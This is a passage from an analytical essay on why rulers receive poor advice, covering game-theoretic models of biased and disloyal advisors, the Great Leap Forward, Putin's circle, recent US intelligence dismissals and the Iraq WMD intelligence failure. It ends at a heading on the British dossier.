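Limits on computation may also help Alice. Bob's method for passing the calibration test is simple, but for other tests the minimax argument shows only that a method exists and doesn't give an easy way to find it. Pomatto lists work by Lance Fortnow and Vohra, and by Tai-Wei Hu and Eran Shmaya, on forecasters with limited computing power. These limits protect Alice only as long as Bob cannot do the necessary calculation.

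Results are most useful to a ruler when advisors answer many of the same questions, the outcomes are known quickly and no single mistake is disastrous. In September 2020, for example, Boris Johnson could have asked both John Edmunds and Sunetra Gupta each week for the probability that daily infections would pass a certain number within two weeks. Their scores would have been some evidence of who understood the epidemic better, although someone can forecast infections well by extending a curve and still be wrong about herd immunity. But scoring ten weekly forecasts would have taken until December, and Johnson had to decide whether to act immediately.

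## Loyalty, competence and the punishment of bad news

A ruler can score advisors' predictions to see who forecasts best, but may have good reason to hire someone else. An able advisor who wants a different policy from the ruler can be less informative than a mediocre one who wants the same policy. In a dictatorship, an able advisor is also better placed to help a rival take power.

### Why advice gets vaguer as interests diverge

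In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much an expert can tell a decision maker when their interests differ and the advice is cheap talk. Suppose the right length for a lockdown is anywhere from 0 to 100 days, and the ruler thinks every length equally likely. The advisor knows the right length but wants the lockdown to last 10 days longer. If the ruler took reports at face value, the advisor would add 10 days. The ruler would expect this and subtract 10, so the advisor would add 20, and so on. The ruler therefore can't believe any exact figure.

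The ruler can believe a vaguer report. Suppose the advisor says only "short" or "long", and he and the ruler both understand "short" to mean less than 30 days. The ruler's best choice is the middle of the range, which is 15 days for "short" and 65 for "long". If the right length is 29 days, the advisor wants 39, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so he says "short". If it is 31, he wants 41, which is closer to 65, so he says "long". He has no reason to lie. An advisor with this bias can credibly use at most two categories. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) uses the same example.

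If the advisor's bias is a share b of the whole range, N categories are possible only when 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The table converts figures from Heller's *Cheap talk and strategic communication* (2026) into days. The typical error is the square root of the ruler's average squared error.

| Extra days the advisor wants | Most categories possible | Ruler's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5.7 days |
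| 5 | 3 | 12.6 days |
| 10 | 2 | 17.6 days |
| 20 | 2 | 24.7 days |
| 25 or more | 1 | 28.9 days |

With only one category, the advisor says the same thing whatever the truth is, so the ruler learns nothing. An advisor who knows everything but wants 20 extra days therefore leaves the ruler with a typical error of nearly 25 days. A loyalist who wants exactly what the ruler wants, and whose honest estimates have a typical error of 20 days, is more useful.

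The categories are also uneven. An advisor who wants 5 extra days can distinguish 0–13, 13–47 and 47–100 days. He can be more precise about short lockdowns because a report that goes against his wishes is easier to believe.

An unreliable messenger can slightly improve the ruler's decisions. Blume and colleagues show that if about one message in 126 gets garbled, the advisor with a bias of 10 days can use three categories, and the ruler's average squared error falls by about 3%. Because the lowest report might be a mistake, the ruler responds to it with a somewhat longer lockdown, which is closer to what the advisor wants.

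### Consulting an expert, a loyalist or both

Migrow and colleagues show that listening to both a biased expert and a less able loyalist can backfire for a ruler. An advisor stays honest only if a lie would move the decision at least twice as far as he wants. Each report moves the decision less when the ruler has more sources of information, so adding a second advisor can give the first a reason to lie.

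In their model, the ruler and each advisor see one piece of yes-or-no evidence each. If the right length is 70 days out of 100, each piece has a 70% chance of pointing to a long lockdown. When the ruler has k equally good pieces of evidence, reversing one of them moves the best estimate by 1/(k + 2) of the range. With two pieces, the ruler's own and one advisor's, a lie moves the estimate by 25 days, so the advisor is honest if his bias is no more than half that, or 12.5 days. Adding a second, equally informed advisor reduces the effect of a lie to 20 days and the largest bias compatible with honesty to 10 days.

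An expert who wants 11 extra days is therefore honest when he is the only advisor but not when he has an equally informed colleague. Alone, he does not lie because a lie would make the lockdown much longer than even he wants. A colleague's report reduces the effect of the lie, which makes it worth telling.

When the loyalist is less well informed than the expert, the ruler's best choice of advisors therefore depends on the expert's bias. If that bias is small, the ruler should consult both, provided that advice is easy to obtain and the loyalist's bias is small enough. Once the expert's bias passes a limit between 10 and 12.5 days, the ruler should drop the loyalist to keep the expert honest. Above 12.5 days, the expert would lie even as the only advisor, so the ruler should dismiss him and bring the loyalist back.

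Additional sources have the opposite effect in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, where they protect the audience by exposing false reports. Migrow and colleagues suspect that extra advisors would also help in their model if advisors cared about their reputations, because the ruler could compare reports. Real advisors usually care about both policy and reputation, so adding one could help or hurt the ruler.

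Migrow and colleagues apply the model to new leaders who inherit experienced officials. Barack Obama kept George W. Bush's defence secretary, Robert Gates, despite their differences over Iraq. Jimmy Carter, who distrusted Washington, relied on associates from Georgia with no experience of national politics. Boris Johnson gave Dominic Cummings, who shared his commitment to Brexit, more influence than career civil servants, which Migrow and colleagues think was a mistake.

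These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. In the model, a loyalist does harm just by being another source of information. Migrow and colleagues blame the trouble in Johnson's government largely on Cummings's inexperience and combative manner. Those traits could have discouraged honest advice even if his presence had not changed how much weight anyone else's reports carried.

### Advisors who might change sides

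The ruler in that model can't lose power. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin consider a dictator whose right-hand man might side with a rival. A competent vizier helps the dictator survive, but he is also better at judging when the rival would win, and so when to switch sides. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of them calls their model a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how something works but not precise forecasts.

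Egorov and Sonin (2023), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, use a similar model that makes the problem easy to quantify. A ruler faces a challenger and doesn't know whether he is safe or vulnerable. If he is vulnerable, he will lose power unless he takes expensive precautions. His lieutenant always notices real danger but may also see danger when there is none, a mistake that more competent lieutenants make less often. After seeing signs of danger, the lieutenant can warn the ruler or falsely reassure him. A lieutenant who gives false reassurance is rewarded by the challenger if the ruler falls and punished by the ruler if he survives.

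Suppose the ruler is vulnerable 20% of the time, and the punishment is five times as bad for the lieutenant as his salary is good. A perfectly competent lieutenant who sees danger knows that false reassurance will bring the ruler down, so he will betray the ruler for any reward greater than his salary. A less competent lieutenant also sees danger half the time when the ruler is safe. When he sees danger, the chance that the ruler is vulnerable is only one in three, so he won't risk betrayal for less than 13 times his salary.

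The table adds the assumption that the challenger's rewards average five times the salary and follow an exponential distribution, so small rewards are more common than large ones.

| False alarms when the ruler is safe | Reward needed for betrayal | Chance the ruler loses power | Chance he takes precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 × salary | 16% | 4% |
| 10% of the time | 3.4 × salary | 10% | 14% |
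| 50% of the time | 13 × salary | 1.5% | 56% |

If losing power would be three times as bad for the ruler as paying for precautions, the second of these three lieutenants is his best choice. If it would be ten times as bad, he should choose the least competent one, even though he will then pay for precautions in more than half his periods in office.

Egorov and Sonin argue that repression raises these stakes. A ruler who has jailed or killed opponents can expect similar treatment if he falls, because his successor would have reason to fear his return. He therefore cares more about loyalty and appoints less competent people, who give him worse advice. Egorov and Sonin predict that a dictator may start out with brilliant advisors and end up with mediocre ones without becoming less rational.

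They acknowledge exceptions, such as the technocratic reforms in Francisco Franco's Spain in the late 1950s. As evidence for the general pattern, they cite research on leaders who died unexpectedly, which found that individual leaders did the most damage in unconstrained autocracies. This supports the idea that bad rulers matter more where nobody can restrain them, but it doesn't show that poor advice is the reason.

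Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, argues that less competent subordinates are more loyal because they have worse prospects if the dictator falls. The next ruler is more likely to hire an able official, who therefore has less reason to keep the current ruler in power. The model predicts that dictators who care about economic performance will hire abler people and lose power sooner. It also predicts that long-serving dictators will not have better economic records, which Zakharov says is what we observe.

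The two explanations differ on how risky it is for a ruler to employ a good economist. In Egorov and Sonin's model, an advisor is dangerous if he can tell when the ruler is vulnerable, so a brilliant economist who knows nothing about plots might be safe to employ. In Zakharov's model, the economist's skill gives him a reason to be disloyal, because a new ruler would want it too.

In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach describes a newer model, developed with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the right-hand man may seize power. Rulers then tend to choose people who are neither too competent nor too incompetent, as Stalin did with Molotov. An inept ruler may not dare to have a right-hand man at all, while an able one can risk appointing an able deputy, as Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü. The model adds a second justification for Machiavelli's claim that an unwise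 prince can't be well advised. Even if such a prince could recognize wise men, employing them might be too dangerous.

### Honest advisors who don't want to seem biased

An advisor may withhold the truth even if he wants exactly what the ruler wants and would never betray him. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) gives the example of a Cold War analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but didn't want to seem soft on communism.

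Suppose the president thinks there is an 80% chance that the analyst shares his aims and a 20% chance that the analyst is a sympathizer who always recommends better relations. An analyst who shares the president's aims has evidence that is right 80% of the time and supports each policy equally often. If such analysts report honestly, the president's trust changes as follows once he learns which policy was right.

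| Recommendation | If it proves right | If it proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Better relations | Falls from 80% to 76% | Falls from 80% to 44% |
| No better relations | Rises to 100% | Rises to 100% |

Because a sympathizer would never oppose better relations, the analyst gains trust by opposing them even if he turns out to be wrong, and loses trust by recommending them even if he turns out to be right. Seeing the results reduces the penalty for honest advice but can't remove it. Judging advisors by results therefore works best when the ruler doubts only their competence, not their loyalty.

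Even an analyst who isn't vain has reason to care about the president's trust, because it affects how much his later advice counts. If the president trusted him completely, his next similar recommendation would raise the president's belief in it from 50% to 80%. With 76% trust, the belief would rise only to 68%, and with 44% trust, to 59%. The analyst may therefore give bad advice now so that the president will listen to him on something more important later. If the analyst cares enough about later decisions, the president learns nothing from him now, because even his advice against better relations stops being believable.

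A president who ignored advisors' reputations wouldn't necessarily do better. Morris points out that concern for reputation also makes biased advisors more moderate and helps the president identify them. These benefits may or may not outweigh the loss of honest advice.

### China's Great Leap Forward

Morris's president draws reasonable conclusions about whom to trust and has no wish to punish anybody. Mao Zedong, by contrast, punished people for bringing bad news. In 1958, he began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize China rapidly and move its peasants into communes. Local officials competed to report huge harvests. The government announced that the country had produced 375 million tonnes of grain that year, and later revised the figure to 200 million. Meanwhile, the state took far too much grain from the countryside, and tens of millions of people died in the resulting famine.

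In July 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the campaign in a private letter to Mao. Mao circulated the letter, dismissed Peng and launched a purge of "right opportunists". Officials could see that reporting failure was dangerous, even in private and after many years of loyal service.

In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) tried to measure how much career incentives influenced officials' behavior. They compared provinces led by full members of the Communist Party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members, who ranked just below them and had much to gain from promotion. Under alternate members, excess grain procurement was about 3% higher and the excess death rate was higher by about 1.1 per thousand people. Political rank alone explained about 17% of the excess death rate.

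These figures are doubtful. In 2023, the *American Political Science Review* published an expression of concern about errors in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, and the original data are no longer available. The notice refers readers to a 2014 article by Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao, and to Kung's 2014 follow-up, *The Emperor Strikes Back*. *The Emperor Strikes Back* compares officials who ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership, since they should have been similar in other ways. The difference in procurement was about three times as large near the line as between the two groups overall. This is what we would expect if officials close to promotion tried hardest to please Mao. But China had fewer than thirty provinces, so few leaders can have been close to the line.

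Even if the result is right, it is clearer evidence of ambition than of fear, and it measures how much grain officials took, not what they reported. An official could have reported the harvest accurately and still taken too much of it. Comparisons between provinces also can't detect pressure that affected all of them equally, as would have happened if Peng's fall frightened every provincial leader into exaggerating by the same amount.

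The famine had other causes too. Unusually for a famine, more people died in regions that produced more food per person. Rigid procurement could explain this even without false reports, since the government kept demanding amounts set after earlier, better harvests. Kasahara and Li (2017) attribute about 12% of the excess deaths in 1960 to grain exports. All these studies rely on records from a period when the government is known to have overstated production, so the overstatement they are trying to understand may also distort their data.

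### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Egorov and Sonin present Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 as the kind of disastrous decision their theory predicts. Their paper explains why a repressive ruler might choose poor advisors, but it has no evidence of what Vladimir Putin's advisors told him.

Some evidence comes from a meeting of Putin's Security Council, which Russian television broadcast three days before the invasion. Putin asked his officials whether Russia should recognize two separatist regions of Ukraine. When Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, hesitated, Putin repeatedly told him to speak plainly until he expressed support. The exchange shows that disagreeing with Putin in public was uncomfortable. It is weaker evidence about private briefings, since both men knew they were being filmed.

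Western officials made stronger claims. In March 2022, CIA director William Burns told Congress that Putin's circle of advisors had narrowed and that questioning his judgement did not help anyone's career. Later that month, White House communications director Kate Bedingfield said that Putin's advisors were misinforming him about his army's poor performance and the effect of sanctions because they were too afraid to tell him the truth. Jeremy Fleming, head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, also said that the advisors were afraid to tell him the truth. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, replied that the Americans did not understand what was happening in the Kremlin.

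Burns, Bedingfield and Fleming may well have been right, but their governments were helping Ukraine and had an interest in making Putin distrust his advisors. They also did not publish the intelligence behind the claims. Bedingfield was talking about how the war was going, not about what Putin heard before he started it.

Russian advisors might also have been honestly mistaken. Scott Berrier, who headed the US Defense Intelligence Agency, admitted to Congress in March 2022 that he had underestimated Ukraine's will to fight. He had no reason to fear Putin, so it was possible to make that mistake without fearing him.

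A credible promise not to punish bad news would have helped if Putin's advisors knew the truth but were afraid to say it. It would have helped less if he had chosen them for loyalty and they knew little, as Egorov and Sonin's theory suggests, because they would have had little bad news to give him.

### Dismissals in the United States

Democratic leaders can't usually jail their advisors, but they can dismiss many of them. In May 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, removed Michael Collins, the acting head of the National Intelligence Council, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. The council produces assessments on behalf of all the US intelligence agencies. The month before, it had concluded that the Venezuelan government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua. President Donald Trump had claimed that it was, and used this to justify deporting alleged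 members of the gang under a wartime law.

Gabbard's office said she was ending the *politicization* of intelligence, which means shaping it to fit policy preferences. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, accused her of causing it, saying analysts would conclude they had to agree with the president to keep their jobs. *The New York Times* reported that Gabbard's acting chief of staff, Joe Kent, had earlier asked for changes to the assessment so that nobody could use it against her or Trump, but the council had kept its main conclusion.

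In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed Jeffrey Kruse, Berrier's successor at the Defense Intelligence Agency. In June, after American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites, a preliminary assessment by the agency had suggested that the attack set the nuclear programme back by only a few months. Trump said the attack had "obliterated" the sites. The official reason for the removal was a loss of confidence in Kruse. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the administration was treating intelligence as a loyalty test.

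The dates of these dismissals are well documented, but their link to the assessments is an inference. Kent's request strengthens the inference in the Venezuelan case, because it shows that the assessment worried Gabbard's staff. In Kruse's case, there is less evidence besides the timing, and Hegseth removed other senior officers on the same day. The administration had also dismissed Timothy Haugh, director of the National Security Agency, in April 2025, when there was no public dispute over an assessment by his agency.

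The dismissals could affect other analysts' advice whatever the real reasons were. An analyst who sees a 30% chance that Kruse lost his job over the assessment has more reason to be careful than one who sees no chance. Even if Gabbard's explanation was sincere, it might not reassure them. If she believed the Venezuelan assessment was politically biased, she was in the position of Morris's president, who trusts an advisor less for giving unwelcome advice.

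An earlier dispute over Iran shows how hard it is to tell whether an advisor has conformed. In March 2025, Gabbard told Congress that the intelligence agencies did not think Iran was building a nuclear weapon. After Trump said in June that she was wrong, she said that the media had taken her testimony out of context and that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks or months if it decided to finish assembling one. Her two statements are compatible, because a country may have the ability to build a weapon without having decided to build one. But after Trump's criticism, she emphasized Iran's ability, which was closer to his view.

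The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to the Ford School of Public Policy, Robert Axelrod suspects that sycophancy contributed to American optimism. He bases this on the observation that both Trump and Putin "reward advisers who agree with them and punish those who don't". Axelrod's theory of plans that usually work but occasionally fail badly gives another reason why advisors might have supported the attack. Neither the observation nor the theory is evidence of what Trump's advisors told him before the attack.

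Advisors might have hidden their doubts about the war, shared Trump's optimism, or warned him and failed to persuade him. The flattered chief executives in Park and colleagues' study heard as much bad news as anyone else and were still slow to change course. To tell these possibilities apart, historians would need to compare what the advisors wrote before the decision with what they believed at the time. Investigators later obtained much of this kind of evidence for the intelligence on Iraq's weapons.

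## Intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, mainly on the grounds that Saddam Hussein was hiding chemical and biological weapons and rebuilding his nuclear programme. He was doing neither. Investigators later read the secret assessments and questioned the people who wrote them, so this is one of the best-documented cases of bad advice to a ruler.

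President George W. Bush appointed the bipartisan WMD Commission to find out what had gone wrong. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) concluded that the intelligence agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons, but had told Bush what they believed. Hardly anyone disputes that they were wrong, but people have since argued about why the agencies believed what they did, and whether they would have put it so strongly to a president who wanted a different answer.

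### Thin evidence and a confident estimate

American analysts had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before. In November 1990, they thought Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the 1991 Gulf War they found that it had been much closer to building one. They also thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents. After Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995, Iraq admitted to making more than 30,000. Both times, analysts learned from the feedback that they had not been worried enough.

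When UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998, the agencies lost their main source of information. As the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq recounts, in December 2000 they still saw no major steps towards a new nuclear programme. Most officials and outside experts thought that Iraq probably had some hidden chemical or biological weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq*. This was a reasonable guess, since Saddam had used chemical weapons before, had deceived inspectors and would not account for his old stocks. Hardly anyone considered that he might have destroyed them and failed to prove it. Wald (2006), in *Analysts and Policymakers*, suggests that he may have kept poor records or, more likely, wanted Iran and Israel to go on fearing him. (Patricia Wald, a retired federal judge, was a member of the Commission.)

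By September 2002, the Bush administration was publicly arguing for war. Senator Richard Durbin asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' joint and most authoritative kind of assessment. An estimate on such a subject normally takes several months, but the agencies finished this one in three weeks and sent it to Congress on 1 October, ten days before the vote on the war. The table compares the estimate with the agencies' earlier assessments and with the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion.

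| Weapons | Earlier assessments | October 2002 estimate | Findings after the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | No firm evidence of a new programme | Programme restarted, with a weapon likely within the decade | Programme ended in 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq could have them | Iraq has them, and makes them in mobile factories | Stocks probably destroyed in 1991–92, and no mobile factories |
| Chemical | 10 to 100 tons | Production resumed, with 100 to 500 tons in stock | No substantial stocks and no credible sign of new production |

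### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001, the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes 81 millimetres across. Iraq said they were for rockets. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and this became the main reason for concluding that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

The Department of Energy, which has the government's leading nuclear experts, disagreed. Its analysts thought the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick for a good centrifuge. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges to make one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for at least 100,000, and no country pursuing a bomb had ever run close to that many. The tubes were also exactly the same size and alloy as those in the rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

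Some experts agreed with the CIA. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, thought it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets, which made the CIA's analysts more confident. But the Center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket, although the Department of Energy had circulated them a year earlier. The Center later conceded that lightweight rockets of this type typically use the same alloy.

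The agencies therefore ignored the real experts on only one of the two questions about the tubes. They outvoted the department that knew most about whether the tubes suited a centrifuge. But the agency with the best credentials to judge whether the tubes suited a rocket was wrong, and anyone who used credentials to settle that question would have been wrong too.

The Department of Energy nevertheless agreed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. It relied on other evidence, such as Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and a report that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. That report turned out to rest on forged documents. The CIA would not have reached the same conclusion from this evidence without the tubes. If each agency had accepted the other's objection, neither would have had grounds for the conclusion. Readers could not tell this from the phrase "most agencies". Only the State Department's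 intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme as a whole.

An Energy Department analyst told the WMD Commission that nobody had put political pressure on the department, but also that it "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting". A former senior intelligence officer said the department's position had "made sense politically but not substantively".

### Curveball

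The judgement about Iraq's biological weapons rested mainly on a story made up by one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named "Curveball". He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. The Germans would not let Americans question him, but they sent his claims to the Pentagon's human intelligence service, Defense HUMINT, which circulated them in almost 100 reports (over 100, according to Wald) between January 2000 and September 2001.

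Defense HUMINT never tried to check on Curveball. Its officials saw their job as passing information on, and thought a source was valid if analysts found the information credible. The CIA's analysts found Curveball's information credible because the technical details were plausible and the story fitted what they already believed. Like a ruler who cannot judge an advisor's competence, they could not judge Curveball's access or honesty directly, so they used his agreement with their own view as evidence of both.

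They also had reasons to doubt him. An American official who met him in May 2000 noticed that he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. By early 2001, the Germans were calling him "out of control" and could not find him. In April 2002, another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his story but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the route his trucks supposedly used. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites.

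It can be reasonable to explain away missing evidence like this. Suppose analysts are 90% sure that the factories exist, and think Iraq hides them so well that a search would fail 80% of the time. A failed search should then lower their confidence only to about 88%. But their confidence must fall a little, because if finding a factory would be evidence for the theory, failing to find one is evidence against it. Some analysts instead counted signs of innocence as proof of deception. For example, they took Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets as a "cover story" that supported the nuclear theory.

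Three other sources seemed to confirm Curveball's story, with one report each. One later retracted the report. The CIA had already judged another a fabricator, but Defense HUMINT failed to recall his report, and analysts used it in the estimate. Goldman's warning about disciples who repeat a guru's opinion applies even more strongly to a hundred reports from one man. Foreign services also exchanged reports without naming their sources, so several could rely on the same informant and appear to confirm one another.

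Nobody had told Secretary of State Colin Powell about the doubts when he used the claims of Curveball and the known fabricator in his speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003.

### The chemical stockpile

The estimate of 100 to 500 tons of chemical weapons rested on even less evidence. In September 2002, the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that there was no reliable information on whether Iraq was making or stockpiling chemical weapons, as the Carnegie Endowment notes. Weeks later, the agency agreed to the estimate.

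Analysts thought the stockpile was growing because satellite pictures of suspected weapons sites showed a type of tanker truck that can decontaminate an area where people are moving chemical weapons. Kerr (2004) points out in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* that these trucks can also put out fires. According to Wald, activity at the sites also seemed to be increasing partly because satellites were photographing them more often. The political scientist Joshua Rovner says in a 2011 essay for FPRI, an American foreign policy institute, that the upper limit of 500 tons came from the size of Iraq's stockpile before the Gulf War, not from new information.

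Two analysts at the National Ground Intelligence Center later complained that the official in charge of the estimate had deliberately left out their view that the stockpile was still below 100 tons. The WMD Commission rejected the complaint. The Center had asked for small changes, such as "up to 500" tons instead of "as much as 500", and had passed up several chances to record a dissent. Still, its analysts, who had been badly wrong about the tubes, were closer to the truth about chemical weapons than most. A reader therefore could not safely have trusted an agency on one question because it had been the most reliable on another.

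### What the public read

On 4 October 2002, the CIA published a white paper, which was supposed to be an unclassified version of the estimate. In the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004), Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller compared the two. The words "we judge" or "we assess" had disappeared from five key findings, which turned opinions into facts. The white paper also left out:

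- the dissents of the Energy and State Departments on the tubes, in place of which it referred to what "most analysts" believed
- the dissent of the Air Force, the agency with the most expertise on drones, which doubted that Iraq's were for spreading biological weapons
- the agencies' admission that they had low confidence in their ability to assess whether Saddam would share weapons with al-Qaeda
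- their judgement that he was unlikely to take such a risk unless he expected an attack

The section on chemical weapons changed too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, it began with "Although we have little specific information" in the secret version but not in the public one.

Wald writes that 15 of the estimate's 40 caveats were left out of the public version. The 15 may be a mistake. The Carnegie Endowment had earlier counted 40 caveats in the declassified parts of the estimate, but its 15 was the number of uses of the word "probably". Carnegie also wrote that other publications and statements usually dropped the caveats, but it did not count how many were missing from the white paper. The side-by-side comparison is better evidence than either total.

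Officials told Senate investigators that they had removed the word "we" for "purely stylistic" reasons, because the paper would represent the whole government. The WMD Commission found that the White House had asked for a white paper in May, before anyone requested an estimate, and that the caveats disappeared when officials tried to reconcile the two documents. These accounts may explain the missing phrases, but they do not explain why someone added "potentially against the US Homeland" to a sentence about biological weapons. The Los Angeles Times reports that neither George Tenet, the head of the CIA, nor the official who oversaw the estimate could say who had added the phrase.

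Most of the changes made Iraq look more dangerous, though Senator Jay Rockefeller said that all of them did. The white paper also left out some alarming claims, including one that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological weapons.

Members of Congress could have read the doubts in the secret version. The political scientist Daniel Nexon, in *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (Duck of Minerva, 2012), quotes the former intelligence officer Paul Pillar as saying that only six senators and a handful of representatives looked at it before voting. According to Pillar, neither Bush nor his national security advisor, Condoleezza Rice, read all of it at the time. The warning that the agencies knew even less about Iraq's nuclear programme than before the Gulf War was on page 13 of 90.

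### What the inquiries found

The Senate Intelligence Committee in July 2004 and the WMD Commission in March 2005 both reported finding no evidence that political pressure had made analysts change their judgements about Iraq's weapons. But according to Kerr, three Democratic senators on the committee argued that officials had pressured analysts by announcing conclusions before the estimate existed and by repeatedly asking them to revise their judgements.

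The WMD Commission relied heavily on what analysts said about themselves. The analysts all denied changing a judgement because of pressure, and many could not see what else they could have concluded. Interviews are a good way to find out about threats and orders, but they are much less likely to reveal that an analyst leaned towards a welcome answer without noticing. Wald accepts that the denials could reflect the questions investigators asked, or self-deception.

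The Commission did describe a setting that discouraged scepticism. Analysts at the CIA's weapons intelligence centre said that managers rewarded judgements that fitted the consensus and discouraged others. One senior official spoke of a "zeitgeist" in which analysts increasingly saw war as inevitable. Wald adds that managers owe their positions to agency heads who deal with the White House, so pressure at the top may reach analysts as their own boss's opinion.

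The Commission had no authority to examine how Bush and his officials used the intelligence, so its finding is no evidence that officials described the intelligence honestly. Wald thinks it unrealistic to expect a president to appoint a bipartisan commission to judge his own credibility in an election year. Some of the officials' statements went well beyond the intelligence. In August 2002, for example, Vice President Dick Cheney said "we now know" that Saddam had resumed his efforts to get nuclear weapons.

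### The case for indirect politicization

Rovner distinguishes two forms of politicization. In *direct politicization*, officials bully analysts into giving them the intelligence they want. In *indirect politicization*, officials signal which answers they want and what will happen to analysts who do or don't provide them. The Commission says it found no evidence of politicization, even under a broad definition that includes analysts distorting their work to please officials without being told to. But it relied on largely the same interviews to look for both forms.

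Rovner argues that relations between officials and analysts changed in mid-2002. Until then, analysts were candid about how little they knew, and officials tolerated or ignored views they disliked. Once the administration moved towards removing Saddam, the assessments became more alarming and more certain, although the evidence was not much better. Officials kept asking about the same issues, which made some analysts suspect that they were trying to get a particular answer. Rovner quotes Vincent Cannistraro, a former CIA official, as saying that "analysts are human, and some of them are also ambitious".

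The timing fits the chemical estimate best. Curveball's reports had already led the agencies to raise their biological estimate in 2000, when Bill Clinton was president. Soon after the CIA learned of the tubes in 2001, it decided that they were probably for centrifuges. Bad evidence is enough to explain both changes.

Rovner's account better explains why the doubts disappeared. In December 2000, analysts wrote that they could not confirm that Iraq had produced biological agents. In September 2002, Tenet told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile units to produce these agents. Curveball was still the main source, and the CIA had more reason to distrust him than before.

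The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) lists five signs of unusual pressure: Cheney's repeated visits to the CIA, officials' demands for raw intelligence, the speed of the estimate, the number of dissents in it, and the Pentagon's creation of its own intelligence operation. The speed and the dissents are weak signs. A senator asked for the estimate within three weeks, and the agencies might have started in July if the CIA's congressional office had passed on an earlier request. The dissents suggest that agencies felt able to disagree. The visits and the Pentagon operation are stronger signs, since analysts could easily have concluded that their most important readers were dissatisfied.

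Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, which made it possible to check the estimate before the war. About two weeks before the invasion, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Rovner points out that neither the American nor the British agencies seriously reconsidered their conclusions. He thinks publishing those conclusions had made them harder to revise, because the agencies would have had to admit a mistake in public. Their belief in Iraqi deception could also have made them less likely to reconsider, since they expected inspectors to miss things.

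### Jervis's test

In a letter to The New York Review of Books, the political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the failure in *Why Intelligence Fails*, proposed a test for political pressure. If pressure explained the weapons assessments, analysts should have moved towards the administration's view on everything it cared about. Yet they never confirmed a link between Saddam and al-Qaeda, though officials wanted them to. Jami Miscik, who ran the CIA's analysis, threatened to quit if the White House kept pressing her about it. Jervis argued that officials had no need to press analysts about weapons, because they already found those assessments acceptable. He did think there was "politicization late in the day", when analysts saw that war was inevitable and got out of the way.

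This is a good test because the officials and analysts were largely the same and only the question differed. It shows that pressure could not always produce the answer the White House wanted, but it is weaker evidence that pressure made no difference to the judgments about weapons.

Nexon replied on Duck of Minerva that officials pick their fights and are more likely to threaten to resign over those they think they can win. Miscik could therefore have stood firm on al-Qaeda even if her agency was giving way on weapons. The test cannot rule this out, but Nexon gave no evidence that it happened. Fulton Armstrong, who served on the National Intelligence Council from 2000 to 2004, also wrote to the magazine. According to Commonweal, he argued that the errors were not so innocent.

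Another reply is that pressure may work only when analysts already half agree. Wald thinks that a judgement's likely effect on policy can subtly influence analysts, especially when the evidence is ambiguous. The evidence on weapons was ambiguous, and most analysts already believed that Saddam had them, but they did not believe that he was working with al-Qaeda. The same pressure could therefore have removed their doubts about the weapons without convincing them of an alliance. If so, Jervis is right that pressure alone explains too little, but Rovner may still be right that it mattered.

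Analysts were also more open about stretching the evidence on Iraq's possible links to al-Qaeda than on its weapons. The CIA's Counterterrorism Center told readers of its paper on those links that it was being deliberately aggressive in looking for connections. Analysts working on the weapons estimate leaned towards the worst case, partly because American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had, but they did not tell their readers they were doing so.

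### The British dossier

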